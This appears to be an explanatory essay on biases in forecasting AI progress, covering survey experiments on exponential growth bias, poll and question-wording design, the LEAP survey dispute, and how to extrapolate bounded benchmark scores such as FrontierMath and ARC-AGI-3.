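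Participants then saw what their own choices implied after 50 years. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers were improving by 50% a year, read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with this conclusion from 1 to 7. A second group did the same task with chimpanzees in place of humans.

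Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees, and the difference between the groups explained about 1% of the variation in answers. Among the 318 people who chose growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, and the difference explained about 3%. Meikle took this as evidence of motivated reasoning, because people would rather see computers overtake chimpanzees than humans.

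Participants who disagreed had seen the compounded result, so a failure to compound can't fully explain their disagreement. They may not have been contradicting themselves either. Meikle asked how fast computers "become more intelligent each year", and a person can answer 50% without believing that this pace will last for 50 years. Such doubt might explain why agreement was lukewarm in both groups, though not why it was lower for humans. The available rates also jumped from 1% to 25%, so anyone who believed the rate was 10% had to choose a number they didn't accept.

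In the fifth study, Meikle asked 639 people how much they agreed with statements such as that computers would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Some participants read versions that added a pleasant consequence, such as freedom to pursue their passions, and others read versions that added an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 without a consequence, 4.15 with a pleasant one and 3.66 with an unpleasant one. People who disagreed with the unpleasant version may have expected AI to improve just as fast but doubted that it would cause mass unemployment.

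In the sixth study, Meikle told some of the 909 participants that computers would replace humans in 50,000 of 125 million American jobs by 2018, and told the rest that computers would help humans with that many jobs. Depending on the version they read, the number would then grow by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. Participants rated how much they agreed that computers would do the same in essentially all jobs by a certain year. Average agreement was 3.99 when the number grew by 50,000 a year and 3.63 when it grew by 50%, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

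This was the only one of the six studies in which the growing quantity had a ceiling, because computers can't take over more jobs than exist. The year in the claim changed along with the growth rate, from 4516 for the fixed increase to 2101 for 10% and 2055 for 50%. People might find 2055 harder to believe than 4516 even if they had never seen a growth rate. The 2055 date also doesn't follow from the rule, since growth of 50% a year would reach 125 million jobs by 2038. The lower agreement at high growth is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth bias. Meikle also expected the bias to be stronger for unpleasant consequences, but the data did not support this.

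### Judging what AI can do now

Other researchers have studied how people judge AI's present abilities rather than how they continue a trend. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people assume that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT (3.5). ChatGPT solved 82% and the average person solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others.

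Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems. Participants gave it a lower chance of solving problems that people find hard, although human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT's results. They also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Human difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected those of 222 people who predicted another person's answers.

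This habit could explain some of the late dates in Meikle's first study even if participants made no error about growth. Doctors need years of training to identify cancer, so people may assume that computers won't be able to do it for a long time. The habit can also make people expect too much of AI on tasks that humans find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model predicts that it would also delay the adoption of an AI system that improves over time, though they did not observe this in participants.

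People can also overestimate how much AI helps them today. In an experiment with 1,237 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that participants expected AI to speed up simple mental tasks significantly, but they took about as long with AI as without it (*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*). Errors about current AI can therefore make a forecast too high or too low, depending on the task.

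Telling people that AI will advance quickly may not change their views much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang told different groups different dates for when AI would threaten jobs. People who read that this was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was far away. But participants saw only a date, so they had no series of results to extrapolate from. They may also not have believed the date.

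*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* provides a model for a more direct experiment. Its participants guessed recent case numbers, and their guesses understated the growth by 45.7% on average. Researchers could similarly ask people for the best AI result in each of the past five years, then show them the true figures and ask them to predict the next one. The first answers would show what people don't know about AI, and the predictions would show how they continue a trend once they know it.

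## Poll designs that hide an alternative or blind the choice

A single forecast can't show whether someone overlooked faster growth or considered and rejected it, but a poll can help distinguish the two by controlling what people see before they answer. In a hidden-alternative poll, respondents judge or make one forecast without seeing a competing one. In a blind-choice poll, they choose between continuations of a series without knowing what it measures or which rule produced each option. Both names are working labels. No published poll on AI forecasts appears to have used either design, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

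The closest example of such a poll is a tiny play-money betting market, Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033*. At one point its prices implied a 33% chance of exponential progress, 24% for "hyperexponential", 12% for linear and 32% for anything else. But traders saw all the options together, each labelled with its growth pattern and a note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The note for the linear option included "no AGI imminent", and the one for the exponential option described some "proto-AGI" as likely. Someone who expected exponential progress without AGI had no option that fitted.

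Meikle's fourth study included part of a hidden-alternative test. It showed people what their own growth rates implied, but did not show them a slower forecast alongside the result.

### Revealing a faster forecast

Suppose an AI system's time horizon has grown from 1 hour to 2 and then 4 in successive years. If it keeps growing by 2 hours a year, it will reach 10 hours after three more years, and if it keeps doubling every year, it will reach 32. A pollster shows people the series and the 10-hour forecast, and asks whether 10 hours looks too low, about right or too high. The pollster then shows them the 32-hour forecast, explains that it assumes continued doubling, and asks the same question about the 10-hour forecast again.

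Someone who changes from "about right" to "too low" had probably not thought of continued doubling. Someone who still says "about right" has seen the faster forecast and not accepted it. The pollster should ask these people why, because some may expect chips or money to run short and others may not have understood the explanation. Anyone who said "too low" at the start did not need the second forecast to reach that answer.

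The change between the two answers can mislead in either direction. Some people will take the second forecast as a hint that the first was wrong and change their answer to please the pollster. Others will repeat their first answer because they don't want to look inconsistent. The pollster can avoid both problems by using separate groups, one that judges 10 hours alone and one that judges it after seeing both forecasts, so that nobody has an earlier answer to change or repeat. But the poll then gives only averages. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second call 10 hours about right, the pollster can't tell which members of the first group would have changed their minds.

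Polling separate groups doesn't prevent suggestion, because seeing any high number can raise people's estimates. Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt found a similar effect in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, where they asked people to predict the results of three economics studies and randomly varied how they answered. The forecasts were generally robust to these changes, but people whose slider covered a wider range gave higher forecasts. The time-horizon poll could show a further group the number 32 without the explanation. If the number alone moves answers as far as the explained forecast does, suggestion probably causes most of the shift, although a few people may work out the doubling for themselves.

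Even a clean result would not show which forecast is better. Someone who switches to 32 may be giving up a sound expectation of slowing because the faster forecast came with a neat explanation.

### Separate judgements and missing options

Research on consumer choices gives another reason for answers to change when a second option appears. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary or $20 for the larger one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one.

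Hsee's explanation was that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone can judge a torn cover. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily judge the number of entries too. Similarly, most people have no idea whether a time horizon of 10 hours is high or low. They may call it about right because they have nothing to compare it with, then change their answer once they see 32 hours. That is a different error from working out a forecast and forgetting that growth compounds. A pollster can check by asking another group about 32 hours alone. If most people in that group also call their number about right, neither group had much of a forecast before being asked.

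Respondents don't necessarily give a more considered answer when they see the forecasts side by side. Comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the options, here the speed of growth. Respondents may then think less about whether anything could stop the growth, since neither forecast mentions that possibility.

Other research concerns possibilities that a question leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full tree put 8% under "all other problems". Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Judging by the answers to the full tree, they should have put 47% in that category, but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics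 made the same kind of mistake.

Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) gives a formula for such results. People judge the probability of a description A against its alternative B as

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that each description brings to mind. The theory's main claim is that splitting a description into named parts tends to increase its total support. When Tversky and Koehler asked students what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Students who gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes produced a total of 73%.

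Suppose that in a poll about AI, "progress stays linear" has a support of 3 and "something else happens" has a support of 1. The formula gives "something else" a probability of 25%. If the pollster splits it into "doubling continues" and "progress stops", and each has a support of 1, their combined probability is 40%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

A list that leaves out continued doubling can make people look too cautious about AI, and a list that leaves out a standstill can make them look too bold. Adding an option can also shift the answers by itself. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people tend to start by giving each listed option equal probability and then adjust too little. That starting probability falls from 33% with three options to 25% with four. A hidden-alternative poll that adds a faster-growth option therefore needs a comparison group that gets an extra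 slower-growth option instead. Only the additional probability people give the faster option, compared with the slower one, would be evidence that they had overlooked faster growth.

### Taking the label off

In a blind-choice poll, respondents see a real series of AI results and choose the continuation they find most likely. The pollster removes the title, units and dates, and rescales the numbers so that nobody recognises them. The pollster produces each continuation with a specified rule, such as adding the last increment or multiplying by the last ratio, but shows respondents only the resulting numbers.

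When a poll doesn't reveal that its numbers describe AI, respondents' choices can't be influenced by hopes and fears about AI, news reports, or a dislike of AI companies. The choices then show how people continue a pattern. If people still choose the linear continuation, motivated reasoning about AI is a poor explanation for that choice. If they choose the exponential continuation for the unlabeled numbers but the linear one once they know the numbers describe AI, a general inability to see exponential growth is a poor explanation for the linear choice.

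Blinding also removes legitimate knowledge. Respondents can take a benchmark's ceiling of 100% into account only if they know that the series is a benchmark score. Their blind answer therefore addresses a different question, rather than being a purer version of their AI forecast. The pollster also can't mark it as right or wrong, because more than one continuation can fit a simple rule. After 10, 20, 40, for example, even 70 fits, since the increases would be 10, 20 and 30.

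Choosing a continuation is probably easier than producing one. In the 1970s experiments, people had to produce numbers themselves, and hardly any got near 22,000, though some might have picked it from a list. A blind-choice poll could therefore show little bias among people who would forecast far too low on their own.

Like a test of training, the poll also needs some series that grow in a straight line or level off, to identify people who simply prefer large numbers.

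### Order, middle options and guesses about the pollster

In both types of poll, people may favour the option they read first, so the pollster has to randomise the order. This is easy when all the options appear together. In a before-and-after comparison, the pollster has to use separate groups, because respondents who have seen the faster forecast can no longer answer as if they hadn't.

Middle options attract people who aren't sure. Simonson (1989) found that a product becomes more popular when it sits between two more extreme ones. In the time-horizon poll, a list of 5, 10 and 32 hours puts the linear forecast in the middle, and a list of 10, 32 and 100 hours puts the doubling forecast there. The pollster can give each list to half the respondents. If most people choose 10 from the first list and 32 from the second, they are choosing by position rather than forecasting. A "don't know"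 option would suit some of them better.

Respondents also treat the options as information about what is normal. In a German study from 1985, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched a day. When the scale began with "up to half an hour" and ended at "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose the top answer. When the scale began with "up to two and a half hours" and had several longer answers, 38% reported watching more than two and a half hours. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described an average viewer.

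A chart can give the same kind of hint. If the vertical axis extends far above the last point, respondents may conclude that the series will rise into that space. Hiding the label doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because respondents who don't know what the series measures have little to go on except how the pollster drew it.

### An invented example with two labels

In an invented poll, a pollster randomly divides 400 people into two groups of 200 and shows everyone the numbers 10, 20 and 40. One group reads that the numbers are an animal population in thousands, and the other that they are an AI system's benchmark score in per cent. Everyone chooses between 60, the linear continuation, and 80, the exponential one. Both are below 100, so both are possible scores. In the population group, 30% choose the linear continuation, and in the benchmark group 60% do.

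The gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = √0.00225 ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 points. The gap is more than six times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 points.

The label changed people's answers even though the numbers were identical, so the respondents can't all have been applying one fixed rule to the numbers. Only 30% of the population group chose the linear continuation, which makes it hard to believe that 60% of people fail to notice exponential growth, as someone who saw only the benchmark group might have concluded.

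But the poll doesn't show that the 60% were wrong, since a linear answer can be sensible for a score that can't pass 100%. It also doesn't show why the label mattered, because the benchmark label mentions both a ceiling and AI, and people might have reacted to either. Pollsters could tell a third group that the numbers are the share of a town's homes with solar panels, which also has a ceiling but is unrelated to AI. If about 60% of that group also chose the linear continuation, the ceiling would be the more likely explanation.

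Adding a group that sees no label would make part of the poll a blind-choice test. If 45% of that group chose 60, both labels would have shifted answers, in opposite directions. If 30% did, the population label would have made no difference, and only the benchmark label's effect would need explaining.

We can also infer little about individuals from the gap. If everyone could answer under both labels without remembering the other answer, the averages would be consistent with anywhere from 30% to 60% of people giving the linear answer only for the benchmark. If it were 60%, another 30% would give the linear answer only for the population.

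### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

A real survey of AI researchers produced an even more striking gap between two wordings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Respondents were randomly assigned to predict either when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or when every occupation would be fully automatable.

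The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. On that reading, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

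The questions differed in more than one word. The occupations version first asked researchers about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had them name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest case may well give a later date. This resembles the fault-tree result, where people gave more weight to causes they could see than to causes hidden under "other". Some researchers may also think an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, in which case the two answers needn't conflict.

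In this survey too, researchers given fixed dates and asked for probabilities expected such machines later than researchers given fixed probabilities and asked for dates.

Counted from 2023, the tasks wording gives 24 years and the occupations wording 93, a gap large enough to affect judgments about extrapolation bias. Someone who saw only the occupations answer might accuse AI researchers of extending past progress in a straight line, while someone who saw only the tasks answer probably wouldn't. Neither date is enough to tell which curve the researchers had in mind, or whether they had one.

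### The panel question with nothing below "slow"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has had its own dispute about wording. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an early question that gave three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. All three described what AI could do reliably and at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone used it.

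| Scenario for 2030 | Freelance software work | Research | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people |
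| Rapid | No human freelancer outperforms AI | Years of research take days, weeks or months | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

Respondents had to divide 100% between these scenarios, none of which had AI standing still or improving only a little. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it, and that the choice of scenarios could pull experts towards expecting more progress. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI more or less stagnated until 2031.

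Murphy replied that the question asked for the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions allowed for very little progress. Some panellists had thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The reply addresses what the question logically covers, but not how people tend to answer it. In the fault-tree experiment, "all other problems" also covered every missing cause, and people still gave it far too small a share. If the experts also gave too little weight to a standstill, the LEAP answers overstate the progress they expect. Critics of linear forecasts usually complain that such forecasts understate progress.

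How much this matters depends on how ambitious the slow scenario was. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. But the Metaculus question sets several conditions that the slow scenario doesn't, and the scenario's robots are slow and sometimes need help. The software part of the scenario already looks much less ambitious than it did in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon on METR's test tasks is at least twice the scenario's 8 hours, although those tasks aren't freelance jobs.

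Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, defended the question by noting that experts gave the slow scenario only 28% on average, so they didn't seem to regard it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that any result could be used to defend the question. If the slow scenario had received 95%, a defender could have said that the experts had seen through the framing. Bouchard is right that asking only one version of a question can't show how its wording affects the answers. The institute would have to give some experts a fourth option, "slower than all of these", and compare their answers with those of experts who saw three.

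Bouchard also cited an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds and saw examples such as being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this difference mostly reflected the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That is a fair reply, since the LEAP answers were much larger. He also said that LEAP was running its own wording tests and would publish them.

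### Predicted votes and probabilities

The scenario question had another problem. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute chose this wording because nobody can objectively check whether progress was "rapid", but a survey of the panel in December 2030 can show how panellists voted. Researchers can then score the forecasts and reward accurate ones.

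The first version of the report nevertheless presented the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Bouchard compared this to treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning, when the actual chance might be 80% or 90%.

In December 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as titotal worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also imagines a panel of 57 people, 49 of whom would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and 13 if it wasn't. The average expected number of votes is

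0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21

which is 37% of the panel. (titotal's own total is 20, a small slip.) An expert who wants to minimise the squared error should therefore answer 37%, although the expert's probability of rapid progress is only 23%. An expert who wants to minimise the absolute error should answer 13 votes, the more likely of the two outcomes.

Votes can also be converted back to probabilities, but only with an assumption about how closely the panel will agree. Suppose a fixed share of the panel picks the scenario that happened and the rest divide evenly between the other two. If experts answered with the average expected vote, the LEAP averages would imply the following probabilities.

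| Share of the panel that picks the true scenario | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 80% | 25.7% | 55.7% | 18.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 72.5% | 7.5% |

The published 23% equals the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel answers correctly. If the panel often disagrees, experts who think rapid progress is quite unlikely could give the same answer.

The results can't be corrected this way, however, because nobody knows which question the experts thought they were answering. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One forecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. titotal suspected that many others had made similar mistakes, because the authors had mixed up the versions in their own report.

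The institute accepted much of this criticism. Murphy agreed that the report should have said "best matching", and by 2 December 2025 the institute had also rewritten the result as a prediction of votes. In the new wording, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, still defended asking about the panel, because even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict how everyone else will vote. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that, but replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might expect the panel to agree and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might expect the panel to vote at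 random.

titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then for the chance that each would win the most votes, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if progress really was rapid. Researchers could score the questions about votes, and the direct one would give them the expert's own view. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) asked when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive. A question about timing suits a study of extrapolation better than a choice of three scenarios for one year, because someone who expects slow progress can give a distant date without having to accept the institute's description of "slow".

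## Why a benchmark score and a population call for different forecasts

An animal population that has grown from 10 to 20 to 40 in successive years will reach 80 next year and 160 the year after if it keeps doubling. A benchmark score can also rise from 10% to 20% to 40%, but two more doublings would take it to 160%, and no AI system can solve more tasks than a test contains. A forecaster who expects steady progress therefore needs another way to extrapolate the scores.

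### Continuing the odds

One way to forecast a benchmark score is to extrapolate the odds, meaning the number of tasks a system solves for each task it fails. Scores of 10%, 20% and 40% correspond to odds of 1/9, 1/4 and 2/3. Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep growing by the same factor. Here they grew by factors of 2.25 and then 2.67, which have a geometric mean of about 2.45. Two more steps at that rate give odds of about 1.63 and 4. Odds of o correspond to a score of o/(1 + o), so the next two forecast scores are about 62% and 80%.

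| Steps ahead | Adding 20 points | Multiplying the odds by 2.45 | Doubling the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 160% |
| 3 | 100% | 91% | 320% |
| 4 | 120% | 96% | 640% |

For two steps, the linear forecast is almost the same as the one from the odds. Someone who forecasts 60% may have ignored the ceiling and the doubling, but the forecast is still sensible. A linear forecast on a benchmark is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. From the third step on, linear extrapolation gives scores that are too high, although the usual complaint is that it gives forecasts that are too low.

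A forecast of 80% for the first step is possible, but it assumes much faster progress than before. The odds would have to rise sixfold in one period, from 2/3 to 4.

Multiplying the odds by a constant is the same as following a logistic curve. The formula for that curve can be rearranged as

y / (K − y) = e^(r(t−m))

where K is the ceiling. With K at 100%, the left side is the odds, and they grow by a factor of e^r in each period. The method therefore works only as well as the logistic curve does. If progress speeds up or stalls, the forecast from the odds will be wrong too.

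The right forecast depends on the starting score as much as on the ceiling. If scores of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% are extended by keeping the growth rate of the odds constant, the next two are about 0.8% and 1.6%, so the score almost exactly doubles each time. Linear extrapolation gives 0.6% and 0.8%. A linear forecast here would be much better evidence that someone had overlooked exponential growth than a linear forecast for a series that starts higher.

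### Populations have ceilings too

Animals run out of food or space, so a population can't double forever either. The same odds calculation works if K is the largest number of animals their surroundings can support.

| Ceiling for the population | Forecast after 10, 20, 40 | Forecast for the step after that |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 147 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 159 |
| None | 80 | 160 |

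Benchmark scores and populations call for different forecasts mainly because they differ in how near they are to a ceiling. A benchmark score of 40% is always fairly near its ceiling of 100%. A herd of 40 animals on an island that can feed 100 calls for the same forecast as that score. If the island can feed 10,000, a forecast that the herd will double at each of the next two steps is almost exactly right.

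Populations can also overshoot what their habitat can support. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska. The herd grew to about 6,000 by 1963, but it had eaten most of the lichen it lived on in winter, and only 42 reindeer were left in 1966. A benchmark score can't rise above its ceiling and then collapse.

A population's ceiling is also much harder to know in advance. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to US census figures and estimated that the population would level off at about 197 million. They had good reason to expect growth to slow, but the population passed their ceiling in the 1960s and had reached 331 million by 2020. A forecaster who expects a benchmark score's growth to slow at least knows that the score can't go above 100%.

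### Why scores follow S-curves

Scores flatten at the end because of the ceiling, but they often start slowly, mostly because of the tasks. A benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and a system's score rises fastest as its ability passes the level where most of them lie.

In two hypothetical tests, task difficulty follows a bell curve with an average of 50. About two thirds of the tasks have a difficulty between 45 and 55 on the narrow test and between 35 and 65 on the wide test. A system solves every task that is easier than its capability, which rises by 10 each year.

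| Year | Capability | Narrow test | Wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 30 | 0% | 9% |
| 3 | 40 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 60 | 98% | 75% |
| 6 | 70 | 100% | 91% |
| 7 | 80 | 100% | 98% |

Capability grew steadily. But someone who followed only the narrow test would have seen no visible progress for two years, then a jump from 2% to 98% in two years, and then a plateau. They might have concluded that AI was stuck, then that it had made a breakthrough, and then that it was stuck again. In year 3, hardly any extrapolation method would have predicted a score of 50% for the following year, because the scores so far contained almost no information about how difficult the other tasks were.

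Real benchmarks differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145 on Epoch AI's index, but a system must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. If the best systems gained a steady 15 points a year, that increase would take over two years on WeirdML and less than 11 months on ARC-AGI.

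On a multiple-choice test, a system that knows none of the answers will still get some right by guessing. With four options per question, a system that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%. Forecasters who don't subtract the effect of guessing before they calculate odds will think the system is much more capable than it is.

Test developers also have a reason to make tests on which current systems score near the bottom of the scale, since a test those systems already pass can't measure further progress. In a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said that it used to be very easy to make a benchmark on which systems started at zero. This has become harder, and Tom Adamczewski, who develops a programming benchmark called MirrorCode, said that AI systems could already do many of its early tasks before it was released. Burnham gave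 GPQA, a set of expert science questions released at the end of 2023, as an example of a durable benchmark, and it lasted about two years.

Developers discard tasks that are too easy, so nearly every new benchmark begins in the flat part of its curve, with scores near zero. A long run of such scores followed by a steep rise may therefore reflect how developers choose tasks more than any change in the pace of AI progress.

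### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3% and most leading systems scored zero.

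Epoch AI published the later scores in *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* for Gemini 3 Pro and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems in a corrected set.

| System | Private problems solved | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
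| o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (corrected set) | 40 of 41 | 98% | 40 |

Over the first three steps, the odds grew by factors of 2.1, 1.6 and 2.6, although the score rose by 6, 6 and 19 points. The odds then rose by a factor of 67, or about six doublings, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, but not in a single jump, because other systems came out between the two. Odds are also very unstable near a perfect score. If GPT-6 Astra had solved one problem fewer, its odds would have been about 20 instead of 40.

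The test also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI let systems process and produce ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the limit. In January 2026 it found that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

Epoch AI later made much larger corrections. It had estimated from a sample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the final figure at 42% of the whole benchmark when the corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

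Errors like these can lower a benchmark's real ceiling unnoticed. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on the original 50. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then have been well over halfway to the ceiling, with odds of 38 to 24 instead of 38 to 62. The true effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed the result. But a forecaster who used 100% as the ceiling for the old test would have fitted the wrong curve, and correcting the test could raise scores even if AI didn't improve.

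The rise from 38% to 98% therefore reflects improvements in both the systems and the test. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed, but corrections to fewer than 20 problems can't explain how a system solves almost every problem.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of simple computer games on a coloured grid in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

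An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on which levels of each game a system completes and how many actions it uses, so it isn't the share of games completed. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player used by the number the system used, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, so a system that completes only the first three can get at most 40%.

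These rules make the slow start slower. A system's score barely rises when it learns to finish a level clumsily, and rises much more when it then learns to play the level efficiently.

When the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private games used for official scores.

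By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software vendor's post, gives Claude Opus 5's official score as 30.16%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Progress seems to have sped up when measured in points, with successive gains from 0.50% of about 7, 22 and 33 points. But the odds implied by the scores grew by a smaller factor each time, about 17, then 5, then 4. Odds are only a rough guide here, because the score isn't a share of tasks, and the systems came out at uneven intervals.

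GPT-6 Astra has a second score, 99.9%, from a different harness, the software that passes the game to the AI system and returns its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every system the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

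The choice of harness made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% on the Standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum. OpenAI had earlier found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

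Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two systems took the test under different conditions, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. Anyone who fitted a curve through 0.50%, 7.8% and 99.9% would treat a change in the software around the AI system as part of the trend.

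Even the fair comparison covers a very large rise in about six months. A forecaster in March who saw several leading systems score between 0.1% and 0.5% had almost nothing to extrapolate from. A very low forecast for September would have been badly wrong, but it wouldn't have shown that the forecaster had overlooked exponential growth, since even a score that started at 0.5% and doubled every month would reach only 32% after six months.

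### Putting many tests on one scale

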